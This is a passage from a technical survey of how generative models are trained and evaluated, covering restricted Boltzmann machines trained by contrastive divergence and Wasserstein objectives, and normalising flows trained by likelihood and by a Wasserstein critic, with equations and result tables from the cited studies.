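Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the biases $b$ and $c$. The probability of an image alone is

$$q(x)=\frac{e^{-F(x)}}{Z},\qquad F(x)=-\sum_i b_ix_i-\sum_j\ln\!\big(1+e^{z_j}\big),\qquad z_j=c_j+\sum_i x_iW_{ij}.$$

The free energy $F(x)$ is easy to calculate, but the normalising constant $Z$ is not. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and 500 hidden units, $Z$ is a sum over $2^{1284}$ states. Summing over the visible layer by formula still leaves $2^{500}$ terms, or about $10^{150}$. The test log-likelihood is minus the average free energy minus $\ln Z$, so for a machine of this size it has to be estimated.

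Gibbs sampling generates images without computing $Z$. One step switches each hidden unit on with probability $\sigma(z_j)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and then redraws each visible unit from the hidden units in the same way. After enough steps, the images follow $q$ regardless of the starting point. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps this takes.

Mixing can be very slow even in a machine with one visible and one hidden unit. If the weight is 20 and both biases are −10, the visible unit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but in each half-step one unit copies the other with probability $\sigma(10)\approx 0.99995$. The visible unit therefore changes only about once in 11,000 steps. If the data are tosses of a fair coin, this machine has the best possible likelihood, yet a run of 100 steps will almost certainly produce the same value at every step.

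### High likelihood without digits, and digits without high likelihood

The gradient of the log-likelihood is a difference between two averages:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\langle x_ih_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle x_ih_j\rangle_{\text{model}} .$$

The data average is easy to compute. The model average requires samples from $q$, and running the sampler to equilibrium before every update would take too long, so in practice training uses only $k$ Gibbs steps. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, compared three recipes that differ in where those steps start:

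- CD-$k$, or contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, starts from training images.
- PCD-$k$, or persistent contrastive divergence, continues from the images that the sampler had reached at the previous update.
- Rdm-$k$ starts from random pixels.

They trained machines with 500 hidden units on 10,000 MNIST digits, with $k=10$, a typical value, then ran each trained machine from random pixels for up to 100,000 steps. They estimated $Z$, and from it the likelihoods, by annealed importance sampling, which moves through a long series of intermediate distributions, starting from one whose normalizing constant is easy to calculate.

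| Recipe | Estimated log-likelihood | Images from random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CD-10 | High | No digits at any point |
| PCD-10 | Very high, comparable to training with 10,000 steps per update | Digits, but only after very long runs, with too many zeros |
| Rdm-10 | Poor | Digits after 10 steps, then far too many ones in longer runs |

The gradient formula explains the pattern. Learning stops when the two averages agree, but with only $k$ steps, the second average is over $k$-step samples instead of $q$. Rdm-10 therefore fits the distribution of images produced by ten sampling steps from random pixels. That distribution can be close to the data's even if $q$ is not, and the likelihood depends only on $q$. In Decelle and colleagues' tests, with $k$ from 10 to 10,000, fully trained Rdm-$k$ machines produced their best images after about $k$ steps and worse ones later.

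In CD-10, the averages agree once ten steps leave the training images statistically unchanged. This puts almost no constraint on states far from the training images, where the machine may place a lot of probability. *Sample-based training of quantum generative models* (2025) gives the quantity behind the method as

$$\mathrm{CD}_k=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,q),$$

where $p_k$ is the distribution reached after $k$ Gibbs steps from the data. If the sampler hardly moves, $p_k$ is almost the same as $p$, and the difference is close to zero however large the KL divergence is. *A Deterministic and Generalized Framework for Unsupervised Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2017) likewise notes that contrastive divergence does not systematically increase the true likelihood of the training data.

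Decelle and colleagues measured the mixing time in two ways. One was the number of steps before an image lost its correlation with earlier images in the same run. The other was the number of steps before runs started from random pixels and runs started from training images gave the same error. Both grew during training, exceeding 10 steps after about 1,000 updates, 500 steps after about 10,000 updates, and 10,000 steps after about 100,000 updates. A value of $k$ that is large enough early in training can therefore be too small later.

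The likelihood of CD-10 may also have been overestimated. If annealed importance sampling misses a region holding a fraction $m$ of the model's probability, the estimate of $Z$ is too small and the log-likelihood is too high by $-\ln(1-m)$. The method's errors tend to raise the likelihood here because $Z$ is in the denominator, whereas they tended to lower it for the decoder networks in the previous section. Even missing 99% of the probability adds only 4.61 nats. Computing the likelihood exactly would not reveal such a region any better, as the mixture of a good model and noise showed.

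Slow mixing also occurs when the likelihood can be computed exactly. *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* (2025) includes an RBM with five hidden units, few enough to sum over all hidden states. The RBM's best average log-likelihood on images of digits was about −154, but its sampler often produced the same digit many times in a row.

### Why reconstruction error is a weak test

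The reconstruction error of an RBM is the distance between an image and the image produced from it by one or a few Gibbs steps. Decelle and colleagues criticised its use as evidence of successful training. A low error shows that data points are locally stable: a sampler started at a real image stays near it for a while. It does not show that the RBM assigns real images the right probability, or that a sampler can reach them from other starting points.

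For example, lowering the two-unit machine's visible bias from −10 to −14.6 reduces the probability of a 1 from 50% to 1%. The data are still tosses of a fair coin, so the KL divergence rises from zero to about 1.61 nats. Yet one Gibbs step reproduces 99.8% of the data, and $\mathrm{CD}_1$ is only about 0.01 nats.

Decelle and colleagues observed the same behaviour in a machine trained with CD-100. When they started the sampler from training digits, it stayed close to the originals for about 3,000 steps and then drifted to images that were not digits. When they started it from random pixels, it almost never reached a digit. This machine would therefore have done extremely well on a reconstruction test of a few steps.

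### The sample-based errors

To judge the images, Decelle and colleagues compared sets of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated examples with four measures:

- The second-moment error is the mean squared difference between the entries of the two covariance matrices.
- The power-spectrum error compares how strongly the two sets vary at each spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine detail.
- The nearest-neighbour test counts how often an image's closest neighbour belongs to its own set. If the sets are indistinguishable, this happens about half the time, and the error is the squared deviation from one half.
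- The compression entropy uses the program gzip to compress a set that is half real and half generated, and compares its size with that of an equally large real set. A larger file means that the generated images are more disordered than the data, and a smaller one means that they lack variety.

The supplement adds other measures, including a third-moment error and FID. The experiment did not measure the Wasserstein distance between the images themselves, so it does not show how that distance would have ranked the three recipes. On MNIST, all the measures followed similar trends. The best images from an Rdm-50 machine matched those from a PCD-1000 machine on two of them, although the PCD-1000 machine used twenty times as many Gibbs steps per update.

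The measures did not always agree. On genetic data from 5,008 people, with 805 binary entries each, machines trained for about 2,900 updates reproduced the second and third moments well but did poorly on the nearest-neighbour test. A model can match the statistics of pairs and triples of variables while the whole examples it generates are still easy to tell apart from real ones.

Likelihood was more informative when Decelle and colleagues applied it to generated images as well as real ones. In a well-trained machine at equilibrium, the average likelihoods of the two sets should agree. Machines whose training had used too few steps failed this test. Their generated images eventually became much more probable than real ones because long runs settled into a few highly probable types.

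### The smoothed Wasserstein distance and its gradient

Montavon, Müller and Cuturi (2015), in *Wasserstein Training of Boltzmann Machines*, changed the objective itself. They trained RBMs to reduce a smoothed Wasserstein distance, also known as the Sinkhorn distance:

$$W_\kappa(p,q)=\min_{\gamma\in\Pi(p,q)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\,D(x,x')-\kappa H(\gamma)\Big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a transport plan and $D$ is the Hamming distance (the number of pixels in which two images differ) divided by its average over pairs of data points. The entropy $H(\gamma)$ is larger for plans that spread each point's mass over many destinations. With $\kappa=0$, the formula gives the ordinary W1 with $D$ as the distance between images. A positive $\kappa$ makes the optimal plan unique and much faster to compute, and it gives the resulting Wasserstein distance a well-defined gradient.

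The gradient follows in three steps.

1. The dual form of the problem supplies a price $\alpha(x)$ for every state: the rate at which $W_\kappa$ rises as the model puts more probability on $x$. The price is high where the model has placed probability far from the data. Adding a constant to all prices changes nothing, since the total probability is fixed.
2. Because $q(x)=e^{-F(x)}/Z$, a change in the parameters $\theta$ alters each probability by $\nabla_\theta q(x)=q(x)\big(\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla_\theta F]-\nabla_\theta F(x)\big)$.
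3. Multiplying the price by the change in probability and adding over all states gives

$$\nabla_\theta W_\kappa=\sum_x\alpha(x)\,\nabla_\theta q(x)=\mathbb{E}_q[\alpha]\,\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla_\theta F]-\mathbb{E}_q[\alpha\,\nabla_\theta F].$$

If the prices are shifted so that their average is zero, the first term vanishes. For a single weight, the derivative of $F$ is $-x_i\,\sigma(z_j)$, so

$$\frac{\partial W_\kappa}{\partial W_{ij}}=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\alpha(x)\,x_i\,\sigma(z_j)\big].$$

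Gradient descent weakens the connection between a pixel and a hidden unit if they tend to be on together in images with a high dual potential, and strengthens it if they tend to be on together in images with a low one.

An image of 14 by 14 pixels has $2^{196}$ possible states, so Montavon and colleagues replaced both distributions with samples. With $N$ generated images $\tilde x_n$ and $N$ training images $x_m$, the Sinkhorn algorithm starts from the matrix $K_{nm}=e^{-D(\tilde x_n,x_m)/\kappa}$ and repeats two updates until they converge:

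$$u_n\leftarrow\frac{1/N}{(Kw)_n},\qquad w_m\leftarrow\frac{1/N}{(K^{\top}u)_m}.$$

These updates rescale the rows and columns until the matrix is a valid transport plan. The dual potential of image $\tilde x_n$ is $\kappa\ln u_n$ minus its average over all the generated images.

The weakness of this gradient is that it averages only over images that the model already generates. The KL gradient contains a separate average over the data, which pulls the model towards real images. The Wasserstein gradient can only shift probability among the generated images, and if none is near the data, no such shift leads in the right direction. Montavon and colleagues therefore minimised

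$$W_\kappa(q,p)+\lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\text{a penalty on large weights}\big),$$

starting from a machine that they had first trained on the expression in brackets alone. An infinite $\lambda$ corresponds to ordinary RBM training.

### Lower distance and less variety

Montavon and colleagues used two data sets. One contained the 5,923 handwritten zeros in MNIST, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. The other recorded the ranges of 6,539 plant species, with 70 binary entries per species, one for each US state or Canadian province in which it could be present. They split each data set equally into training, validation and test sets. The RBMs had 400 hidden units, $\kappa$ was 0.1, and $\lambda$ was 0, 0.1, 1, 10 or infinity.

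On both data sets, lowering $\lambda$ from infinity reduced the Wasserstein distance and raised the KL divergence. Lowering it too far made the Wasserstein distance rise again. Training without the initial KL phase led to degenerate solutions, so in practice the Wasserstein objective was used to fine-tune machines that already had a reasonable likelihood.

Ordinary RBMs generated noisy zeros that covered the whole range of the data, while Wasserstein-trained RBMs generated clean, round zeros with well-defined outlines. However, the Wasserstein-trained RBMs' zeros fell into a few dense clusters and left out much of the variety in real handwriting. These RBMs also generated plant ranges that were compact and typical, but less diverse than the real ones.

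The lower distance is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Montavon and colleagues evaluated the models with the same smoothed distance they had used for training, again calculated from samples. If smoothing or sampling makes clusters look better than they are, it biases the test score as well as the training.

### Completion and denoising

Montavon and colleagues also tested the machines on two tasks where performance depends on the distance between images. For completion, they hid nine pixels (a 3-by-3 patch for the zeros) and considered all 512 ways of filling them in. For denoising, they flipped four of twelve chosen pixels and considered the 495 possible originals. The score was the average Hamming distance between the true image and the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each answer.

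The Wasserstein-trained RBMs did at least as well as ordinary RBMs and kernel density estimates on both data sets. Most of their error was bias, because they consistently moved unusual images towards the nearest cluster. Ordinary RBMs spread their probability over many answers, so much of their error was variance.

This score can reward a model for producing too little variety. Suppose a hidden pixel is black in 70% of the images that match the visible part. A model with exactly the right probabilities gives the wrong colour with probability $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$, split equally between squared bias and variance. A model that always predicts black is wrong only 30% of the time, and all of its error is squared bias. Good completion and denoising results therefore do not show that the Wasserstein-trained machines had learned the data distribution better.

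### Where the clusters come from

The exact, unsmoothed Wasserstein distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so minimising it exactly with a sufficiently flexible model would not cause clustering. The clusters may instead come from the smoothing, the estimation from samples, or the limits of the RBM and its training.

The published version, Montavon, Müller and Cuturi's *Wasserstein Training of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, tested the effect of smoothing by varying $\kappa$ from 0.025 to 0.4. Stronger smoothing drew the generated examples closer together on all three data sets, which now included 128-bit codes for MNIST digits. In the limit of very strong smoothing, the transport plan spreads the mass of every generated example equally over all the data points. Each generated example is then best placed at the point with the smallest average distance to the data, so they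 should all move to the centre.

The exact form of the smoothing also matters. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Wasserstein Distance for Discrete Generative Modeling and Clustering Analysis*, add a KL divergence from the plan to the independent plan $p\otimes q$, which pairs points at random, instead of subtracting the plan's entropy. The two versions are related by

$$\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,p\otimes q)=-\kappa H(\gamma)+\kappa H(p)+\kappa H(q).$$

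For $N$ distinct, equally weighted examples, $H(p)$ and $H(q)$ are both $\ln N$ wherever the examples lie, so the two versions give the same gradient. For exact distributions, $H(q)$ depends on the model, and the two versions have opposite effects.

A Gaussian example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the data are a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions and the cost is squared distance, rescaled to average 1 between two random data points. Among Gaussian models with equal variance in every direction, the KL version is smallest at a variance of $1-\kappa d$, or zero if $\kappa d$ exceeds 1. The entropy version is smallest at $1+\kappa d$. In ten dimensions, the KL version is therefore smallest at a variance of 0.7 for $\kappa=0.03$ and at a single point for $\kappa=0.1$. Montavon and colleagues defined the distance with the entropy term but calculated it from samples, where it acts like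 the KL version and shrinks the model. Their cost was not squared, so these exact numbers do not apply to their results.

Sampling can cause shrinkage without any smoothing. Montavon and colleagues compared 100 points from a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions with 100 points from a Gaussian model with standard deviation $\theta$. Even at $\kappa=0$, the distance was smallest for a $\theta$ below the true value of 1. In the NIPS reviews of *Wasserstein Training of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2016), one reviewer read the best $\theta$ off the graph as about 0.65, then fitted the same kind of model by maximum likelihood about ten times and got values between 0.95 and 1.05.

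The same reviewer at first suspected that the Wasserstein objective was inconsistent, but withdrew the claim of a fatal flaw because the sample was small. The reviewer still criticised the paper's convergence rate, which was $n^{-1/11}$ in ten dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes $2^{11}=2{,}048$ times as many samples. A later section explains why a Wasserstein loss on small batches favours cluster centres.

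Another reviewer attributed the clusters to the entropy term. To separate the causes, the first reviewer proposed training an RBM with the KL divergence plus an entropy penalty and no Wasserstein distance, but the main text of the published paper omits this comparison. The available tests show that smoothing and small samples can each shrink a model, but they do not show how much each contributed to the clusters in the trained RBMs.

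Clusters are useful for some purposes. Ye and colleagues restrict a different kind of generator to a small number of candidate images and train it with the smoothed distance, so that they become typical examples of the data. On MNIST, the resulting groups matched the digit labels for 62.1% of images, compared with 53.2% for k-means.

### Training and evaluation since these experiments

Likelihood remains the usual objective for RBMs. *Sample-based training of quantum generative models* describes contrastive divergence as the main practical method, and *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (2026) notes that theory assumes equilibrium while training uses short Gibbs runs. Wasserstein training has practical drawbacks too. TU Berlin's *Wasserstein RBM*, the demonstration code for the 2016 paper, processes the whole training set at every update, so its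 notes recommend considering other software for large applications.

The main changes have been in sampling and in estimating the likelihood. Béreux and colleagues studied data that fall into separate clusters, such as a set of MNIST images containing only zeros and ones. In machines trained on such data, ordinary Gibbs sampling rarely crossed from one cluster to another in 10,000 steps, and they estimated that proper sampling would take at least one to ten million. They introduced three methods:

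- Before normal training, they fit a simplified RBM to the main directions of variation in the data. On clustered data, this improved both the test likelihood and the balance between clusters. It made little difference on the full MNIST set or on photographs of faces.
- To estimate $Z$, they use the machine's own parameters from successive stages of training as the intermediate distributions. On machines with at most 20 hidden units, where the exact value was available, this was more accurate than standard annealed importance sampling.
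- To generate samples, they run copies of the machine from different stages of training in parallel and exchange states between them. Early copies move easily between clusters, so the final machine reaches all of them much sooner.

The likelihood can now be tracked during training at little extra cost, which was impractical when Decelle and colleagues ran their experiment.

Sekimoto and Yasuda (2026), in *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, confirmed the role of mixing in RBMs with ten visible units, which are small enough for exact calculation. With one Gibbs step per update, the log-likelihood of the training data first rose and then fell. As it fell, the errors in the estimated gradient grew and the second-largest eigenvalue of the sampler's transition matrix approached 1. The sampler therefore took longer and longer to become independent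 of its starting point. Their alternative passes a state up through a stack of smaller RBMs and back down in a single move. Training with it was more stable and avoided many of the failures.

*Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines* (Feng, Guo and Yang, 2026) proves that if no bias is negative and every nonzero weight is above a fixed positive constant, the mixing time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of units. With negative weights, it can grow exponentially. Ordinary training does not keep weights positive, so this result does not cover most trained machines.

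Researchers now also use Wasserstein distances to evaluate RBMs and their samplers. *Ratio Divergence Learning Using Target Energy in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024) trains RBMs on a different divergence and reports a one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, on which the new method does not score best. *Energy-based generator matching* (2025) compares 2,000 examples from a neural sampler with 2,000 reference samples from an RBM. It reports the W1 distance between the energies of the two sets and the W2 distance between the examples themselves, projected onto two dimensions. A small distance between energies with a large distance between examples suggests that the sampler produces plausible examples but misses some clusters.

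## One invertible network trained by likelihood and by a Wasserstein critic

For RBMs of realistic size, researchers can only estimate the likelihood. In 2017, two groups avoided this problem by using an image generator whose density can be computed exactly. Each group trained the same network once by maximum likelihood and once against a Wasserstein critic, so differences in the scores came from the training, not the architecture.

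### The real NVP network

The generator was real NVP ("real-valued non-volume preserving"), a normalising flow that Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio introduced in *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016). It consists of many simple invertible steps, called coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$, leaves $a$ unchanged, and rescales and shifts $b$ by amounts that depend on $a$:

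$$a'=a,\qquad b'=b\odot e^{s(a)}+t(a).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and $s$ and $t$ are neural networks. The layer leaves $a$ unchanged, so the inverse is $b=(b'-t(a))\odot e^{-s(a)}$. Computing it doesn't require inverting $s$ or $t$, so both can be arbitrarily complicated. The next layer changes $a$.

Let $f$ be the whole chain of layers from an image $x$ to a code $z$ of the same size, and let $G$ be its inverse. To generate an image, the network draws $z$ from a standard Gaussian and computes $G(z)$. The density of an image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

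$$\log q(x)=\log\mathcal N(f(x);\,0,I)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ expands volume around $x$. If $G$ squeezes a small region of codes into a hundredth of its volume, the probability in that region stays the same, so its density becomes a hundred times higher. For most networks the determinant would take far too much computation, but in a coupling layer the matrix of derivatives is triangular, so the log-determinant is the sum of the entries of $s(a)$.

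Invertibility also means that encoding an image with $f$ and decoding it with $G$ returns the original, apart from rounding errors, whatever the weights are. A real NVP with random weights has a reconstruction error of zero even though its samples look nothing like images. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't measure how well such a model has learned its data.

### Better faces with a worse density than uniform noise

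Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, trained real NVPs with 7, 13 and 19 invertible transformations. They used MNIST digits and 32-by-32 colour photographs of faces from CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity pictures. For training with a Wasserstein critic, they followed the original Wasserstein GAN recipe, which keeps every critic weight between −0.01 and 0.01 and usually updates the critic five times for each generator update.

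The critic-trained generators made more coherent faces than those trained by maximum likelihood. The difference was clearest at the smallest depth, where the likelihood-trained generators produced patches that looked right locally but did not fit together into a face.

The likelihood-trained models did better on likelihood, however. The deepest one scored 4.27 bits per dimension on validation images. The critic-trained models scored above 8 bits, which is worse than uniform guessing, and they got worse as training went on. A histogram for the deepest critic-trained model showed low log-probabilities for all 19,867 validation images, so a few outliers did not cause the poor scores. The scores on training images were just as bad, so overfitting was not the cause either.

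Danihelka and colleagues also scored each model on its own samples. The likelihood-trained model averaged 4.35 bits per dimension, close to its score on real images, as expected of a good model. The critic-trained model averaged −1.12. The score can be negative because generated images, unlike the test data, contain no added uniform noise. The critic-trained model's scores on real and generated images differed by more than 9 bits per dimension, or about 28,000 bits per image.

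These averages can be read as volumes. A uniform density covering $k$ grey levels in every coordinate gives $\log_2 k$ bits per dimension, so 4.35 bits corresponds to about 20 levels and −1.12 bits to less than half a level. The critic-trained model had assigned nearly all its probability to a region of almost no volume.

### Why the two scores react so differently

A Gaussian example shows how a distribution can be this thin and still be close to the data in Wasserstein distance. Suppose that in $m$ directions the data have a small standard deviation $\sigma$ while the model has an even smaller one, $\tau$, and that the two agree in all other directions. Then

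$$W_2^2=m(\sigma-\tau)^2,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=m\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac12-\ln\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\right).$$

With pixels between 0 and 1, $m=3{,}000$ of the 3,072 directions, $\sigma=0.01$ and $\tau=0.0001$, W2 is 0.54. This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 grey levels out of 256 per coordinate, which few people would notice. The KL divergence is about 15 million nats, or 7,000 bits per dimension. Reducing $\tau$ further hardly changes W2, which cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt m\approx0.55$, but the KL divergence grows without limit.

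In a flow, this mismatch is visible in the codes. The inverse $f$ stretches the thin directions so that the codes of generated images have standard deviation 1. Real images vary a hundred times more in those directions, so their code values are around 100. Compared with a model of the right width, the determinant adds only $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats per direction to the log-likelihood, while the Gaussian term subtracts about 5,000.

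Danihelka and colleagues calculated the codes of the validation images and reported the first two coordinates, which should each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviations were 1.06 and 1.03 under maximum likelihood, but 3.95 and 8.96 under critic training, where the second coordinate also had a mean of 1.62. The Gaussian term for that second coordinate lowers the critic-trained model's average log-likelihood by about 41 nats, compared with 0.5 nats for a correct model.

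Large codes could also mean that the model's probability was in the wrong place, and the shifted mean suggests this was part of the problem. The more direct evidence for thinness is that the critic-trained generator's matrix of derivatives had a low rank, so moving the code in most directions barely changed the image.

Partial reconstruction was informative, although full reconstruction was not. Danihelka and colleagues kept half of a real image's code, redrew the other half from the Gaussian, and decoded the result. The decoded images resembled the model's ordinary samples when it was trained by likelihood, but not when it was trained by a critic, because the kept half then had values that a draw from the Gaussian would almost never produce.

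The exact Wasserstein distance favours neither thin distributions nor clusters. However, widening a thin model distribution reduces the distance only slightly, and a neural critic with limited weights may not detect the difference. Danihelka and colleagues suggested that a more powerful critic might detect the excessive correlation between pixels. They also found near-infinite negative log-densities with the original GAN objective, which does not use a Wasserstein distance.

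### A critic used only for evaluation

To compare the models by W1, Danihelka and colleagues trained an independent critic to separate validation images from generated ones, without passing its gradients to the generator. They kept the critic's architecture and weight limits fixed so that the unknown scale factor in its estimate of W1 would stay roughly constant between models. The next section covers how far such an estimate can be from the true W1.

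The deepest likelihood-trained model had the smallest distance from the data as measured by the independent critic, consistent with the likelihoods. The shallowest and deepest critic-trained models were about equally far from the data. Both had trained against the same critic architecture, which suggests that the critic limited them more than their depth did.

The independent critic also revealed overfitting. Danihelka and colleagues used it to measure the distance from generated images to the generator's training images and to test images, neither of which the critic had been trained on. If a generator has learned only general features of the data, the two distances should be the same on average. The distance to the training images was much smaller, for both kinds of training. The likelihoods of the critic-trained models had shown no such gap, probably because the thin directions gave every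 real image an extremely low likelihood, whether or not it was in the training set.

A small distance between a model's samples and a test set cannot rule out copying of the training images, as the stored-images model showed. Comparing the samples' distance to the training images with their distance to the test images is a better check, and a later section applies the same idea to diffusion models.

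### Flow-GAN and its hybrid objective

Grover and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Flow-GAN, with real NVP on CIFAR-10 and an earlier flow called NICE on MNIST. They too found that likelihoods got worse throughout training with the critic, on both training and validation images. The critic's loss levelled off early, so it did not reflect this decline.

They then trained the generator on both objectives at once:

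$$\min_G\max_f\;\Big(\mathbb E_{p}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{z}[f(G(z))]\Big)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{p}[\log q(x)] .$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives pure critic training, and a very large $\lambda$ gives maximum likelihood. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid with $\lambda=1$ had a best Inception Score of 3.90, compared with 2.92 for maximum likelihood and 5.76 for critic training, so it closed about a third of the gap. Its likelihood was 0.67 bits per dimension worse than the likelihood-trained model's, or about 2,060 bits per image.

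These comparisons hide how bad the critic-trained likelihoods were, because Grover and colleagues took the best likelihood and the best sample score from different points in training. The 8.53 bits per dimension mentioned earlier for one of their CIFAR-10 models was the best value under critic training, and that figure later rose into the thousands and beyond. For MNIST, they also reported likelihoods for the saved models with the best samples. The table shows log-likelihoods in nats, on a scale where a uniform density scores 0. The MODE score is a version of the Inception Score that accounts for how common each digit is in the training data.

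| Training on MNIST | Best MODE score | Best test log-likelihood | Exact log-likelihood of the model with the best samples | Its estimate by annealed importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 7.42 | 3,335 | 3,288 | 2,584 |
| Wasserstein critic | 9.24 | 1,604 | −26,350 | 2,916 |
| Hybrid, λ = 0.1 | 9.37 | 3,343 | 3,122 | 2,703 |

The hybrid's best score on each measure beats those of both alternatives. But the hybrid model with the best samples has a likelihood 166 nats below that of the corresponding likelihood-trained model. The hybrid still gives up very little likelihood for much better samples, which fits the Gaussian example, where widening a thin distribution improves the likelihood enormously and barely changes how the images look. Danihelka and colleagues obtained a similar result when they combined the objectives on their shallowest network. The faces it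 generated became more coherent, and its likelihood was not much worse than with maximum likelihood alone.

The last column of the table shows that annealed importance sampling ranks the three models in the reverse of their true order, which qualifies the earlier results on GAN likelihoods. The method requires Gaussian noise, which fills in the directions where a model's distribution is so thin that it ruins the exact likelihood. Danihelka and colleagues therefore noted that the method would not detect the problem.

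Grover and colleagues measured the thinness using the determinant of the generator's Jacobian. On MNIST, the log-determinant averaged −4,170 under maximum likelihood, −5,184 for the hybrid and −15,588 under critic training. If the difference between the first and last figures is spread evenly over 784 dimensions, the critic-trained generator compressed each direction about two million times more than the likelihood-trained one did. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding factor was about 19.

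### Whether later GANs reach real images

GANs have improved greatly since these experiments, and some now have excellent FIDs. Friedman and Weiss (*Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, 2024) tested whether such models can produce their training images. For a given image $x$, they searched for the code $z$ that minimised $\|G(z)-x\|$, starting from several points. One of the models was StyleGAN-XL, which has an FID of 1.94 on ImageNet.

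The search recovered generated images almost exactly, but the remaining error for training images was roughly ten times larger. The closest match to a photograph of a bird was a realistic picture of a different bird. Reconstruction error is informative here because an ordinary GAN's code is much smaller than an image, so a given image may have no code. The search may have missed some codes, but it succeeded on generated images, so missed codes are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

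Friedman and Weiss also estimated test log-likelihoods. StyleGAN-XL scored 7.27 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, while a diffusion model with a worse FID (2.92 against 1.88) scored 2.99. This is weaker evidence than the search, because the GAN's figure comes from annealed importance sampling with added Gaussian noise, the method that had reversed the order of the Flow-GAN models. Both results still agree with the 2017 findings that a model can have good sample statistics while its distribution misses most real images.

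### Recent flows

According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in normalising flows declined around 2021 and 2022 as diffusion models improved, and returned with Apple's TarFlow. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) reports that models of this type now generate images and video and sample from physical systems. TarFlow also appears at first to resolve the conflict between good likelihood and good samples. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a record 2.99 bits per dimension on 64-by-64 ImageNet, against 3.20 for the best earlier model in its comparison, and an FID of 2.66, close to those of diffusion models.

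TarFlow divides an image into patches, then rescales and shifts each one. A Transformer predicts the scale and shift from the preceding patches. Successive blocks process the patches in opposite directions. As in real NVP, the inverse is exact and the determinant is easy to compute.

The two records, however, belong to different models. The model with 2.99 bits per dimension was trained on images with the usual uniform noise. When Zhai and colleagues generated images after training with that noise, they had constant numerical problems and got no sensible output. They suspected that stretching such a narrow distribution to fill a Gaussian makes the transformation ill-conditioned. The model with an FID of 2.66 was trained on images with Gaussian noise. For pixel values between −1 and 1, this noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, more than twenty times the spread of the uniform noise.

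No model could score 2.99 on images with that much noise. Adding independent noise to data cannot give a result with less entropy than the noise itself, and the best possible score equals the entropy. A standard deviation of 0.05 is 6.4 grey levels, so the limit is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(2\pi e\times6.4^2\big)\approx4.7\ \text{bits per dimension}.$$

Zhai and colleagues' samples also do not follow the density their model computes. After generating a noisy image $y$, they remove the noise with Tweedie's formula, $\hat x=y+\sigma^2\nabla\log q(y)$, which gives the average clean image for $y$ if $q$ is accurate. They also apply guidance, which pushes each of the model's predictions towards the requested class and away from its prediction without a class label. In one test, guidance lowered the FID of the same trained model from 25.3 to 5.7.

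When Zhai and colleagues held the noise and sampling procedure fixed and varied the number of blocks and layers, models with a lower training loss also had a lower FID. Every model in that comparison was trained to maximize likelihood, as in the PixelSnail and VD-VAE experiment.

In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that with little noise, training was less stable and the images had rich texture but poor overall structure. More noise improved the structure, but removing the noise in a single step left the images blurred. Their model, iTARFlow, trains at many noise levels, generates an image at the highest one and removes the noise in several steps. It reached an FID of 1.68 on 64-by-64 ImageNet.

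Applying the multi-step denoiser to the output of an ordinary TarFlow lowered the FID from 5.22 to 2.08, although the flow, and therefore its likelihood, did not change. The larger images still contained visible failures, including completely black backgrounds.

Other successors applied the flow to an autoencoder's codes instead of to pixels. The table gives each model's best FID for an ImageNet resolution, always with guidance.

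| Model | What its exact density describes | FID |
|---|---|---|
| TarFlow | Images with Gaussian noise | 2.66 at 64 × 64 |
| iTARFlow | Images with Gaussian noise, at many levels | 1.68 at 64 × 64 |
| STARFlow | Autoencoder codes with Gaussian noise | 2.40 at 256 × 256 |
| SRC-Flow | Compressed features of noisy image representations | 1.65 at 256 × 256 |

In *STARFlow*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) lowered the FID from 2.96 to 2.40 by replacing the denoising step with a decoder fine-tuned on noisy codes, which again leaves the flow's density unchanged. In *SRC-Flow*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) came closest to the best diffusion models, whose FIDs on the same task are about 1.1. They state that their exact likelihood applies to the compressed features, not to images, because the decoders are not invertible.

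Jiang and colleagues varied how many numbers they kept for each image patch. The negative log-likelihood per dimension was lowest with 8 or 16, but the guided FID was best with 32. They concluded that very compact features are easy to fit but lose information needed for the images. Changing how many numbers are kept also changes the data each flow models and the entropy of that data, so the order of the likelihoods does not show which flow has the smaller KL divergence from its data.

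## Estimating the Wasserstein distance from samples

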